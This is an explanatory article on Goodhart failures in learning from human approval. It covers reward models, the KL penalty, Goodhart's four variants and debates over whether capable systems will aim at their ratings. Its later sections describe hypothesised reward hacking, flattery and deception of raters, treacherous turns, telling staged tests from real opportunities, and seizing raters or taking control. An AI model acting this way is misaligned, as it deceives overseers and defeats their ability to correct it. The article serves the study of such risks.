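# Goodhart failures in learning from human approval

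## How human ratings become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. People compare samples of the system's output, a second model learns to predict their choices, and training then shifts the system towards behaviour that the second model scores highly. Developers turned to the method for tasks where good work is easier to recognise than to define. After OpenAI used it for its InstructGPT model in 2022, it became a standard stage in building chat assistants.

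The main weakness of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is that it rewards what people approve of, and people sometimes approve of the wrong thing. Goodhart failures, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, happen when somebody optimises a measured stand-in for a goal, called a *proxy*, and the goal stops improving or gets worse. In RLHF, the proxy is human approval, or a model's prediction of it, and the goal is the *intended outcome*, meaning what the raters wanted the system to achieve.

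### From a wish to a policy

Human approval is only a proxy for what people want, but it can be a better one than a hand-written formula. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) give the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. It is not clear how to define success as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough formula often produces behaviour that satisfies the formula but isn't what the person wanted. The team, from OpenAI and DeepMind, instead asked people to compare pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. For each pair, a person marked one clip as better, both as equally good, or the pair as impossible to compare. Contractors took three to five seconds on an average pair. About 900 of these choices, which took less than an hour of a person's time, were enough to teach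 a simulated robot to do backflips. According to OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula for the same trick and got a less elegant backflip.

For a language model, the path from intended outcome to training signal has four steps. The intended outcome might be that an assistant should answer questions truthfully and usefully, but no optimiser can take that sentence as input.

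The second step is therefore a person's judgement. A *rater*, someone who scores or compares a system's outputs, reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from a public dataset called PRISM. When asked who is president of South Africa, one model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer. The training data includes this choice but not the reason for it. The rater may have liked the correct name, the note of caution or the greater length, and the label is equally consistent with all three.

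The training signal also depends on the *rating process*, the procedure that turns behaviour into a score, including what raters see, how long they look and what mistakes they make.

In the third step developers gather many such choices and fit a *reward model*, a model that predicts which output a rater would prefer. Usually they take a pretrained language model, remove its final output layer and put in its place a layer that returns a single number. The fit relies on a formula for paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

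P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = e^r(x, y₁) / (e^r(x, y₁) + e^r(x, y₂)) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are two answers to it, and y₁ ≻ y₂ means that the rater prefers y₁. P is the probability of that preference given the prompt. The reward r(x, y) is the score the model assigns to answer y, and e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns a difference in reward into a probability. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer whose reward is one point higher wins about 73 per cent of comparisons, and one whose reward is three points higher wins about 95 per cent. Fitting the model means finding the r that makes the recorded choices most probable. This is the r that maximises the average, over all pairs, of the logarithm of σ(reward of the winner − reward of the loser).

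This formula depends only on differences in reward. Adding ten points to every reward changes none of its predictions, so a reward of 4.2 means nothing by itself. A reward model can therefore rank answers, but it has no fixed score below which an answer is harmful.

The formula's other property is that it tolerates inconsistent raters, since it gives even the weaker answer some chance of winning. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10 per cent chance that the rater responds at random, because people make mistakes even when the difference between answers is extreme. Under that assumption, the predicted preference never exceeds 95 per cent. But both allowances cover only errors that don't consistently favour one kind of answer. Suppose raters choose according to u(x, y) + b(x, y), where u is the answer's worth judged by the intended outcome and b is a mistake that raters repeat, such as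 giving extra credit for a confident tone. The fitting procedure then recovers the sum. It cannot separate u from b using comparisons alone, and more comparisons from the same raters under the same conditions only make the estimate of the sum more precise.

The fourth step produces the *policy*, which is the system under training, seen as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. Training adjusts it towards this objective:

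maximise over π:  E[r(x, y)] − τ · E[KL(π(·|x) ‖ π₀(·|x))]

Here π is the policy, and π(·|x) is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible answers to prompt x. E means an average. In the first term it is taken over prompts from the training distribution and the policy's answers to them, and in the second over the prompts alone. π₀ is a reference policy, usually an earlier version of the same model that has been trained to imitate good answers written by people. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or *KL distance*, which is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π favours answers that π₀ would rarely give. The positive number τ sets the penalty for each unit of KL distance. Developers commonly approach the maximum with proximal policy optimisation, an algorithm that limits the size of each update.

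The penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect. Without it, as Liu and colleagues explain, the policy may drift far from its starting point and exploit the reward model's weaknesses. The objective's exact solution, which real training only approximates, makes π(y|x) proportional to π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/τ). For example, the reference policy might answer a question with an honest admission of doubt 90 per cent of the time and a confident error 10 per cent of the time. If the error earns two more points because raters favour confidence, the optimal policy gives it 45 per cent of the time with τ = 1 and 86 per cent of the time with τ = 0.5. A larger τ would make the error less frequent, but it would hold back real improvements by the same rule, since e^(r/τ) depends only on the sum u + b, not on how much each part contributes.

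Some variants, such as direct preference optimisation, fit the policy to the comparisons without training a separate reward model. In others, a second language model or a checking program assigns the score. *Grader* is the general term for whatever assigns the score. In all these variants the score can still differ from the intended outcome, though a program that checks a sum makes different mistakes from a tired human rater.

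### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by people who want to use it for control. The popular version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. In his course lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, Nathan Lambert credits it to Hoskin in 1996.

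Lambert distinguishes *over-optimisation* from overfitting, which newcomers often confuse with it. A model that overfits has memorised its training examples and does worse on fresh examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy gets better at earning the proxy score, even on fresh examples, but its training has continued past the point where a higher score brings it closer to what users wanted. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this pattern in detail.

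In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) use the term "Goodhart effect" for cases where optimisation breaks the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, and they distinguish four ways this happens.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. If the measured score is M = G + error, where G is the goal, then picking the highest M selects partly for G and partly for lucky errors. Suppose a rater's moods and slips vary as much as the quality of the answers does. If both are normally distributed, an answer that scores two points above average is, on expectation, only one point better than average. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is also mild, since high-scoring answers are still better on average than the rest. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of agents that are part of their own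 environment, says this variant seems the easiest to beat, because Bayesian reasoning can discount a high score in advance.

In *extremal* Goodhart, optimisation moves into a region where the earlier relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. This can happen because the model of the relationship was too simple. If raters only compared answers with two to eight steps, and liked the more detailed ones, a reward model may learn that more steps are better, and a policy may then give sixty steps for boiling an egg. The relationship itself may also change beyond some boundary. For example, raters who check a one-page proof line by line may judge a forty-page proof by how it looks. Raters would have caught the first problem if they had been shown the sixty-step answer, but asking them to judge the long proof again would not fix the second.

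*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone changes a feature that correlated with the goal but did not cause it. Suppose that well-rated answers tend to cite sources because careful research led to both the citations and the quality. A developer who trains the model to add citations to every answer gets the citations without the research. Gao and colleagues use answer length as their example. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so a reward model can learn to score longer answers higher, and selecting for high scores then produces longer answers that are no better. The researchers expected this to look much like regressional Goodhart in their experiments.

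The *adversarial* variant requires another agent with its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate it with a story, which they treat as possibly legendary, in which British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras to make the streets safer, and people bred cobras to collect the money. An equivalent in RLHF would be a policy that predicts which claims raters check, gets those right and invents the rest. Such an agent can use any of the other mechanisms, by seeking out extremes or tampering with causes. Gao and colleagues did not expect this in their experiments because their models were too weak, but they warned that the regularities they found might break down once models were strong enough.

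In the adversarial case, the policy targets a rater's blind spots, so it must have some representation of where they are. Noise, extrapolation and misleading correlation can spoil training even when the policy represents nothing about its raters.

Optimising an imperfect measure does not always harm the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation of the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on the tails of the discrepancy between measure and goal, which describe how often very large errors occur, and that long tails make the strong form more likely.

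Whether maximising a proxy helps or harms also depends on the starting point. Neth's philosophical paper *Against Proxy Optimization* builds on a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell to consider a world with two goods, x and y, whose true value is x + y. Resources limit them to non-negative combinations in which 2^x + 2^y is at most 20. The proxy counts only x, so maximising it brings x to about 4.25 and y to zero, for a true value of about 4.25. That is a loss for someone who started with three units of each good, worth 6, but a small gain for someone who started with two of each, worth 4. In both cases the result falls short of the best attainable value, about 6.6. Applied to ratings, the example suggests that training on approval can improve a crude system even while qualities that raters overlook get worse, and that a system already good in those respects has more to lose.

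### The hand in front of the camera

The best-known failure of learning from approval comes from the same 2017 project that produced the backflip. The researchers wanted a simulated robot to grasp an object, and raters judged its attempts from video. OpenAI reported that the robot placed its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) notes that the raters mistakenly gave this behavior high reward. The researchers dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped raters judge depth.

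Policies of this kind can arise without any intent to deceive, although OpenAI wrote that they "trick the evaluators". The agents in this project began by acting at random. If some random hand positions happened to look like a grasp, approval would have been enough to make those positions more frequent. The policy need not have represented a camera or a person watching through it.

The raters made the mistake, because they saw a flat picture and believed something false about it. A reward model that predicted their verdicts perfectly would have reproduced the mistake. In another failure from the same project, the error came from the reward model, which had to extrapolate from early play to behaviour the raters had not judged. Christiano and colleagues had tried training it only on comparisons from the start of training, with no new ones as the policy changed. In Pong, this sometimes produced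 an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to score, which led to extremely long volleys. They concluded that human feedback has to continue while the policy learns. Ngo and colleagues cite a similar failure in language models, where text scores very highly with the reward model but badly with human raters.

The two kinds of error add up. Let r be the reward that the model assigns to some behaviour, a the approval that raters would give if they saw it, and u its worth by the intended outcome, all on a common scale. Then

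r − u = (r − a) + (a − u)

The first bracket is the reward model's error and the second is the raters'. Showing the finished behaviour to the raters distinguishes the two. If they reject it, as people reject garbled text that a reward model scores highly, the reward model was wrong, and new comparisons can correct it. If they approve but a better-informed check finds the behaviour bad, the raters were wrong, and more of their comparisons will entrench the mistake. Changing the rating process helps in that case, as when the white lines gave the same raters a better view.

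Technical work on over-optimisation often concerns only the first bracket. Lambert reports a list of error sources from a 2023 talk by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI: the reward model cannot fit preferences perfectly, it overfits its training data, and the policy trains too hard against it. All of these errors are judged against the raters' preferences, which were themselves at fault in the robot hand example.

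### A hypothesis in three stages

The robot hand was a crude failure, and its makers caught it. Eli Tyre and John Wentworth's dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023) describes one way such failures might develop as systems become more capable. Early in training, a system has no clear model of how its ratings are produced. Its motives form piecemeal from individual cases, and training strengthens whatever surface features go with approval, including *spurious features*, which accompany approval in the training data without making the outcome better. Later, the system models the rating process in detail, including the raters' habits and blind spots, and can pursue high ratings for their own sake. Wherever ratings conflict with the intended outcome during training, pursuing ratings earns more reward, so training favours that aim over the one the developers had in mind.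 Early weakness would hide the danger, because a system that cannot predict its raters makes mistakes they can see. Ngo and colleagues expect something similar of *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score by a route the designers did not intend. They think it may be crude and easy to detect at first, but that people will later struggle to tell whether a policy has improved or has learned which misbehaviour goes unnoticed.

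All of this is a hypothesis to be tested. The dialogue offers general arguments about learning but no experiments, and a system might pass through the first stage without reaching the last. Wentworth thinks a sufficiently capable system will aim at the ratings. Tyre doubts this at several points, and his doubts lead towards a rival view, that motives a system learns early, such as an aversion to hurting people, persist after it comes to understand its raters. The third view is that developers can measure and correct rating errors, as they did when they drew white lines around a simulated hand.

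## The view that a capable system will aim at the ratings

Wentworth was not the first to expect that a capable system would aim at its ratings. The argument took shape over two decades of essays and online exchanges, some of them older than RLHF itself. At its strongest it has five premises:

1. Raters make systematic errors. They prefer some worse outputs to better ones, in ways that anyone who knew the raters well could predict.
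2. Some of these errors turn up in training. There, choosing the output that will rate highest earns more reward than choosing what the raters wanted, and elsewhere it earns just as much.
3. The best predictor of the ratings therefore includes the errors, and a system that becomes good at predicting its raters will learn them.
4. A system with general abilities works by modelling the world, fixing on a target and searching for ways to reach it. Training favours the target that earns the most reward.
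5. A weak system has neither an accurate model of its raters nor many ways to exploit them, so its good behaviour is poor evidence about a stronger one.

If all five hold, a capable enough system trained on people's approval will pursue that approval even when doing so harms them.

### Rewarding smiles

In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed training machines to recognise human happiness in faces, voices and body language, and then using those signs to reinforce the machines' behaviour. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objected that a network that had learned from smiling people might put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same category, and that a superintelligent machine built on that network might then fill the galaxy with microscopic smileys.

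In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky quotes an indignant reply from Hibbard, who expected that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, machines would recognise human expressions more accurately than people do, and would certainly not mistake a molecular picture for a person. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard also accused Yudkowsky of confusing reinforcement learning with one particular algorithm, the feed-forward neural network. Hibbard saw reinforcement learning only as a framework that separates a machine's motives from its means of achieving them.

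Yudkowsky answered that a superintelligent machine could tell a tiny smiley from a human smile, but that this would not solve the problem. It could recognise that a tiny smiley and the smile of someone with a badly burned face are both unusual, but that does not decide which of them counts as a positive example. There is also no single correct abstraction, since an apple is at once a red thing, a product of evolution and a good with a price. A perfect recogniser would even make Hibbard's plan worse, because a machine that is rewarded for smiles and never confuses them with happiness will go on producing smiles.

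Hibbard seems to have been closer to right than Yudkowsky about whether a machine could learn to recognise human happiness. Fifteen years after *Magical Categories*, Wentworth expects a system to form a roughly human concept of happiness without any labelled examples. Yudkowsky's point about reward still holds, because knowing what people meant gives a machine no reason to pursue it if training rewarded something else.

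### Good behaviour in a weak system

Arbital's *Context disaster*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, uses the smiling machine in a fable about growing ability. Programmers train a system to produce smiles. While it is weak, it can do this only by performing its tasks well. Then it gains control of some simple robots and discovers tickling, and the programmers patch its goal to rule that out. Later it reads Wikipedia and works out that heroin would produce a great deal of what it counts as happiness. It can now predict how the programmers would react, so it leaves heroin alone, behaves as reassuringly as it can, and waits. Eventually it turns every galaxy it can reach into tiny computers that run whatever meets its definition of happiness with the fewest resources.

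Part of the trouble in this story comes simply from having more options. Let U be whatever the system maximises and V the value of the result to people, with zero standing for never having run the system. Π₁ is the narrow set of policies open to it early on, and Π₂ is the wider set open to it later. Arbital's condition for a disaster of this kind is, in simplified form:

π₁ = the policy in Π₁ with the highest expected U, and V(π₁) > 0

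π₂ = the policy in Π₂ with the highest expected U, and V(π₂) < 0

Suppose a good answer brings five smiles and is worth 5 to people, while a bad answer brings one smile and is worth −1. A system that chooses whatever brings the most smiles gives the good answer. If it can also give people heroin, which brings fifty smiles and is worth −100, it chooses heroin. Its goal is the same in both cases, and it was not deceiving anyone when it gave the good answer.

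Concealment is a different mechanism, which Arbital calls a treacherous turn, following Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. While still weak, the system already predicts that its course will end badly by human standards, but it shows its programmers what they hope to see, so they expect a good outcome. This requires a system that can model its programmers and has goals far enough in the future to make waiting worthwhile.

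The philosopher John Danaher had argued that developers could test a system in a constrained environment and release it only if it behaved well. Yudkowsky replied with a story about a possible con man. The man is due to hand over a billion dollars on Wednesday, in a transaction that would let him steal ten billion instead. Asking him for five-dollar bills on Tuesday will not reveal whether he is a con man, since he would hand them over either way. The evidence has a likelihood ratio of about one to one, so if the odds that he is a con man start at one to nine, they are still one to nine after a hundred bills.

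Danaher worried that on this reasoning no amount of evidence could clear a system of suspicion. Yudkowsky agrees only about the short-term results of a strategic system's outward behaviour. He thinks other evidence could count, such as a permanent record of the system's thought processes that would capture its first intention to hide them.

The con man comparison holds for an agent that already has a plan and understands its observer, but it applies much less to a weak system. A system that cannot predict its raters cannot imitate a better system to deceive them, so its behaviour is reliable evidence of its present motives. That evidence is an unreliable guide to later behaviour only because the system may have more options then. A system growing from weak to strong might also pass through a stage where it tries to exploit its raters and visibly fails, as the tickling machine did. Whether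 that stage protects anyone depends on how developers respond to the warning.

### Item 20 of "AGI Ruin"

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, published in June 2022 and available on the website of his institute, MIRI, is a long list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, would kill everyone. In item 20, he argues that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so a system that learns faithfully from their feedback will learn a mistaken description of what they want. He concludes that perfectly maximising the rewards people assign would kill them.

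Yudkowsky calls this "a fact about the territory, not the map", meaning that the fault is in the raters and would remain however good the learner became. Fitting a reward model, for instance, cannot separate an answer's worth from a mistake that raters repeat. One reader of *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* gave the example that most people, if asked the most they would spend to save one child from dying of leukaemia, will say there is no limit. A model that predicted this answer would be modelling raters well, even though no society could act on the answer.

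Item 20 describes what happens if a system optimises hard for human ratings, but leaves open whether training produces such a system. As Wentworth points out, it is compatible with a system that learns from labelled examples of happy and unhappy people, produces more happy people on request, and never aims at the labels. In MIRI's text of the list, Yudkowsky also grants that people could solve the problems on it with a hundred years and unlimited retries. He thinks the danger is having to succeed on the "first critical try". A predictable rating error is much less worrying if people can make the mistake once, notice it and recover.

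### A concept without an aim

Tyre opens his conversation with Wentworth by asking why item 20 should be lethal. He reasons that a reward model with predictable errors would be wrong in some places, and people would lose some value there. Wentworth thinks the word "bias" is misleading because it suggests the ratings are roughly right, when he believes they are wildly wrong in many situations. He says Goodhart problems are "about generalization, not approximation", and that an approximation does no harm if it is accurate everywhere.

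A short calculation supports him. Let r be the rating of an option and u its real worth, on the same scale, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε. Let p be the option with the highest rating and q the option that is really best. Then

u(p) ≥ r(p) − ε ≥ r(q) − ε ≥ u(q) − 2ε

If every rating is within ε of an output's true value, the highest-rated output is at most 2ε worse than the best one, however many outputs the system searches. For example, if ratings are never off by more than one point, the loss is at most two points. But if ratings are that accurate only for the kinds of output raters have seen, the calculation gives no limit on the loss, because the highest-rated output may be of a kind nobody has seen.

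Tyre was unconvinced at first. At twenty he had tracked how many pages he read per day, and had drifted towards light books that went quickly. This looked to him like a crude approximation failing in a familiar situation. By the calculation's definition, though, page count was never accurate everywhere, because it was badly wrong for light books from the start. The error mattered little until he had a reason to choose them. "Generalisation" in Wentworth's sense therefore includes options that were always available but few people would have picked.

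Wentworth draws on the psychology of happiness for evidence that ratings go badly wrong. He recalls from a textbook that different measures of happiness agree poorly, and that people's feelings during an activity match neither their forecasts nor their memories of it. Queues might take up 95 per cent of a day at a theme park but only 30 per cent of the memory, so a rating given afterwards would misrepresent the day. These recollections and rough guesses make it plausible that people misjudge their own experience, but they do not measure how often raters misjudge an AI system's answers.

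Tyre then proposes a more generous scheme, in which developers give a powerful system a trillion examples of situations that people would call happy, including a thousand awkward cases. The system might then learn a concept of happiness that is good enough to rely on, even though people can't give it an exact definition. Wentworth expects that the system would organise some of its thinking around a human-like concept of happiness, but he guesses that the process that plans its actions would not use this concept as its target.

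Wentworth thinks the result might turn out all right if developers could aim the planning process at a "pretty good" concept of happiness. He therefore disagrees with Tyre mainly about which concept training selects as the aim, and less about the precision of human values. A system with a good model of the world will have concepts of both human happiness and the process that produces its ratings. Whenever these concepts lead to different actions in training, acting on the concept of the rating process earns more reward.

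This advantage might be small. If raters misjudge ten of a thousand training cases, a system that aims at ratings earns the top rating in all thousand, compared with 990 for one that aims at happiness. Whether this 1 per cent difference would change the system's aim depends on how sensitive training is to small differences in ratings, and on whether motives the system acquired earlier resist being replaced, as Tyre suspects. If the raters knew everything, the difference would vanish. Wentworth accepts that his problem might then go away, but adds that ratings alone would still not determine which aim the system ended up with, and that the two aims could lead to different behaviour after training.

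What the system would do depends on what its concept of the rating process refers to. If it refers to a hypothetical person looking at snapshots of the world, the system would arrange whatever the cameras see and could do anything with the rest. If it refers to the actual raters in their building, the system might lock them into mechanical suits that press the thumbs-up button. If it refers to the software that stores the ratings, the system might just fill a database with approvals, which is why Wentworth considers this case relatively lucky.

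Tyre objects that training would punish such behaviour, since developers could give the system a chance to seize raters in a simulation and rate it very badly if it did. Wentworth replies that if the system had a detailed model of its training, that model would include the simulations. The system would predict that seizing simulated raters would lead the real raters to give it a low score, so it would refrain, and training would reinforce that reasoning. When it later had the chance to seize the real raters, the same reasoning would lead it to expect excellent scores, so it would seize them.

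Unlike Arbital's patient machine, this system never has to deceive anyone or think beyond the current episode. It pursues the same target by the same reasoning throughout. But it does have to tell real raters from simulated ones. The argument weakens if it cannot, because a system that thinks it may be in a simulation risks a very low score each time it acts on such an opportunity.

Tyre also describes a difficulty for anyone who hopes the system will learn something simpler and kinder. The system must generalise beyond its individual lessons, or it might learn not to stab people with pine-handled knives and conclude that birch-handled ones are fine. He wants it to learn something like "violating a person's bodily autonomy is very bad". But if it generalises further, to the process that produced all the lessons, it would no longer be safe in the way he hoped. He gives no mechanism that would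 stop generalisation at the point his hope requires.

Wentworth's argument has a gap in its premise about search. He makes the "very rough claim" that a system is general to the extent that it works by modelling and searching rather than by fixed urges. Tyre replies that GPT-4 is fairly general but may be closer to a collection of overlapping rules of thumb. Wentworth concedes that people are mixtures of instinct and search, and that AI systems might be too, depending on whether they become very powerful during training or only afterwards. If a system is made mostly of habits, training could reward flattery without making the system aim for high ratings.

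### The training game

Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures* (2022) develops the argument through a detailed scenario in which an imaginary company, Magma, trains a model, Alex, on many different tasks, with human feedback as a large part of the reward. Cotra assumes that companies race to build the most powerful systems they can, that this training is enough to produce a system that can automate scientific research, and that developers take only basic precautions against a takeover. If all three hold, she thinks AI systems will more likely than not eventually seize control from people. She adopts the first and third assumptions to see what would happen if nobody made a special effort, without claiming that they are true.

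Alex comes to understand its training roughly as a university student understands being marked by a professor whose political opinions affect the grades. It then has an incentive to play what Cotra calls the *training game*, which means making its behaviour look as desirable as possible to the people in charge while knowingly disregarding their intent wherever that would raise its reward. She imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would probably get more reward for hiding or softening the finding than for reporting it. She argues that modern raters must have blind spots too.

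Most of the harm in the laboratory might amount to white lies and flattery, which people also use with their employers. Cotra is concerned about the strategy behind them. A straightforwardly honest system can at best earn the same ratings as one that aims at high ratings, and only if training contains no situation in which Alex could see that dishonesty would be rated higher.

The obvious remedy is to use better raters. Cold Takes' *Appendices*, a companion piece by Cotra, considers a series of tests in which twelve-year-olds judge Alex's honesty as it talks to nine-year-olds, then older pupils judge its honesty as it talks to the twelve-year-olds, and so on. Alex might learn from this that someone better informed is always watching. But a system that understood its situation would also know that the supply of better raters runs out, and could always behave as if the best available raters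 were judging it. Requiring Alex to justify its answers should work well in mathematics, where proofs are easy to check, but less well in economics or policy, where the most persuasive argument is often not the most correct.

Cold Takes accepts that these measures have some effect. If Magma stages opportunities to cheat and punishes Alex for taking them, Alex may leave real opportunities alone because it cannot always tell them from staged ones. Varying the raters may also help, since Alex would often be unsure whose prejudices to appeal to. Cotra claims that uncertainty changes Alex's best strategy but still leaves it a reason to strategize, since some tactics, such as flattery, work on almost everyone.

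Cotra is equally doubtful about learning from failed attempts. If Magma catches Alex trying to escape human control and gives it a large negative reward, that may teach Alex to avoid anything people could later discover and punish. A successful takeover would escape punishment, so she expects the penalty to encourage Alex to wait until it can succeed. This is her answer to the hope that people will notice exploitation while systems are still clumsy. It relies on Magma responding only with penalties. A company that stopped, investigated and changed its training method would not fit her third assumption.

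Alex might also acquire a sincere wish to help people. Cotra grants that this is more likely than an arbitrary goal, because helpful impulses would raise Alex's reward early in training, before it understood its situation. But she argues that a benevolent Alex would still have to flatter and mislead people to keep its reward high, or training would push it away from acting on its benevolence. By the end of training, it would behave in the laboratory like a system with a quite different goal, and developers could not tell which they had.

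### Raters as something to predict

Ngo and colleagues state the argument more cautiously. They start from *situational awareness*, a term they take from Cotra for the ability to identify and use knowledge about oneself and one's circumstances. A system with a great deal of it would know which behaviour its supervisors want and what would displease them. *Situationally-aware reward hacking* means behaving as intended most of the time and exploiting errors in the reward only where the system predicts that nobody will notice. For example, the system might work out which lies the developers' tools could expose and tell only lies they could not.

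Some of their evidence concerns the knowledge this strategy requires. An early version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85 per cent of a set of questions about topics such as its own architecture and training. In another test, it identified without error which news articles could not have been in its pretraining data. Both results show that a model can draw on facts about itself when asked, which is very different from using them unprompted to raise a score.

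Other evidence shows that systems can come to track an evaluation without understanding it. Ngo and colleagues cite a 2001 experiment with digital organisms, small programs that evolve by selection. The organisms evolved to recognise when they were being evaluated, stopped the unwanted behaviour until the evaluation ended, and then resumed it. They also cite work in which researchers gave language models examples with false labels. Smaller models commonly ignored the labels, while larger ones picked up the consistent error and produced more falsehoods. This supports the premise that better predictors learn the errors in their data, though these models were imitating examples in a prompt without being rewarded for it.

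*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center that Cotra co-wrote with two others, isolates the same problem in a setting where motives hardly matter. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault and has an accurate internal model of what is happening there. Its developers train an additional component, the reporter, to answer questions about the vault, and they score its answers against what people conclude from watching the cameras. They want the reporter to translate the guarding system's internal model into plain language, but they might instead get a *human simulator*, which predicts what a person watching the cameras would believe and gives that as its answer.

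The two reporters give the same answers on training cases that people judge correctly. If a thief takes the diamond and leaves a convincing picture in front of the camera, the translator reports a theft and the simulator reports that the diamond is still there. If such a case is included in training with the label "diamond present", the simulator gets the better score. This can happen without the reporter wanting approval, because it is trained to fit the labels, which record what people believed.

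Tyre asks Wentworth whether ratings would stop being lethal if developers solved this problem completely, so that raters knew everything the system knew. Wentworth answers "maybe" and adds that anyone with that much access to a system's internals should have better ways to give it an aim than rewarding it for ratings.

### Where its holders disagree

Wentworth expects the system to aim at its own concept of the rating process. According to Wentworth, Yudkowsky would expect it to aim at some alien concept that matches neither what people wanted nor how they rate. That fits Yudkowsky's reply to Hibbard, where he argues that many different abstractions agree on the training examples and nothing singles out the human one.

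Cotra leaves open whether Alex would want reward or have a complicated set of motives shaped by its training history, much as evolution selected people for genetic fitness but left them with desires for companionship, money and prestige. She thinks either kind of system would eventually try to take control. Ngo and colleagues expect a mixture of goals. Consistent rating errors could produce the goal of being as convincing as possible. A system might also fixate on the mechanism that delivers its reward, even if the raters never erred. Other goals, such as acquiring resources, might persist because they often coincided with reward. Ngo and colleagues allow that, with luck, a system would also learn good goals strong enough to prevent serious misbehaviour.

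These differences affect how each view can be tested. If Wentworth is right, changing what a system believes about its grader should change its behaviour even when the task stays the same. A system with one of Yudkowsky's alien aims would respond to that change only while it had a reason to please its raters. If systems showed no such response, that would count against Wentworth's view but have little bearing on Yudkowsky's, which makes Yudkowsky's harder to test.

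### Which premises are empirical

The claim that raters make systematic errors is empirical, and researchers can measure how large the errors are and how often they arise in training. By definition, the higher-rated output earns more reward, even when the rating is wrong. Mathematically, the best possible predictor of ratings reproduces every regular error in them. But a real network may still fail to find the errors, and training cannot reward an exploit that the system never tries.

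The argument depends most on its premise about targets, and both parts of that premise are empirical. Systems may or may not act by searching for ways to reach an outcome they represent, and training may or may not replace an older motive that works well enough with one that earns slightly more reward. The con man's likelihood ratio is a matter of logic, but it would take experiments to find out how soon systems become able to act like the con man and how visibly they fail before then.

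In 2022 Cotra thought the models of the day lacked the creativity and situational awareness to play the training game, and compared experiments on them to aliens studying mice to find out whether an approaching human spaceship was dangerous. Experiments on what newer systems believe about their graders have since made the question easier to study. Cold Takes describes a kind of result that would shift her view. Researchers would first show that a model can do something, such as recognise the colour red. They would then design training that rewards the model for using that ability, for instance whenever it approaches a red object, and correctly predict that it would do a specific other thing instead, such as approach purple objects. She would want many such correct predictions in different domains.

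Her standard is demanding because critics must say in advance exactly how training will fall short of the highest reward. Someone who doubts the conclusion could make the weaker prediction that a motive which served a system well before it understood its raters will still guide it afterwards.

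## The view that motives learned early persist

The prediction that a system will keep its old motives after it discovers its raters depends on what reward does to a learning system. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner accepts that training favours behaviour that earns reward, but he doesn't think this means the trained system wants reward. He reserves the term *reward optimiser* for a system that reliably chooses getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward. A person like this would choose the reward of eating pizza, without any pizza, over a pizza that gave no reward. Turner thinks training can produce such systems but usually won't.

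### The robot and the webcam

Turner offers a variation on Hibbard's smiling machine. A person watches a robot through a webcam and presses a button whenever it makes them smile. Each press strengthens the computations that led to it. The robot's tasks get harder until it becomes generally intelligent, and Turner asks what it will do next.

One common prediction is that the robot will kill the person and hold the button down forever. Another is that it will paralyse the person's face into a smile. Turner considers both possible but unproven, because each assumes that the presses will leave the robot with a single dominant goal, and that this goal will match the way people describe the set-up. He expects the presses to produce a collection of responses that different situations trigger, such as telling a joke when someone is nearby. He also thinks something will probably go wrong, though he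 doesn't know what.

REINFORCE, one of the simplest training methods that his argument covers, shows why he separates earning reward from wanting it. After the system takes action y in situation x and receives reward R, the method changes the network's parameters θ by

Δθ = α · R · ∇_θ log π(y|x)

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy takes action y, ∇_θ log π(y|x) is the direction of parameter change that makes y more likely, and α sets the step size. The reward only scales this change, or reverses it if the reward is negative. If the robot told a joke because it saw a person, the update tends to strengthen the link between seeing people and telling jokes. If it told the joke because it expected a button press, the same update tends to strengthen that reasoning.

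Turner applies this view to a robot that is rewarded with a button press for putting rubbish in a bin. Its computations so far have been about rubbish, so learning what the button does gives the robot no motive to press it. The robot may even have a reason not to press the button, since doing so would reinforce pressing, and a robot that cared about pressing would collect less rubbish.

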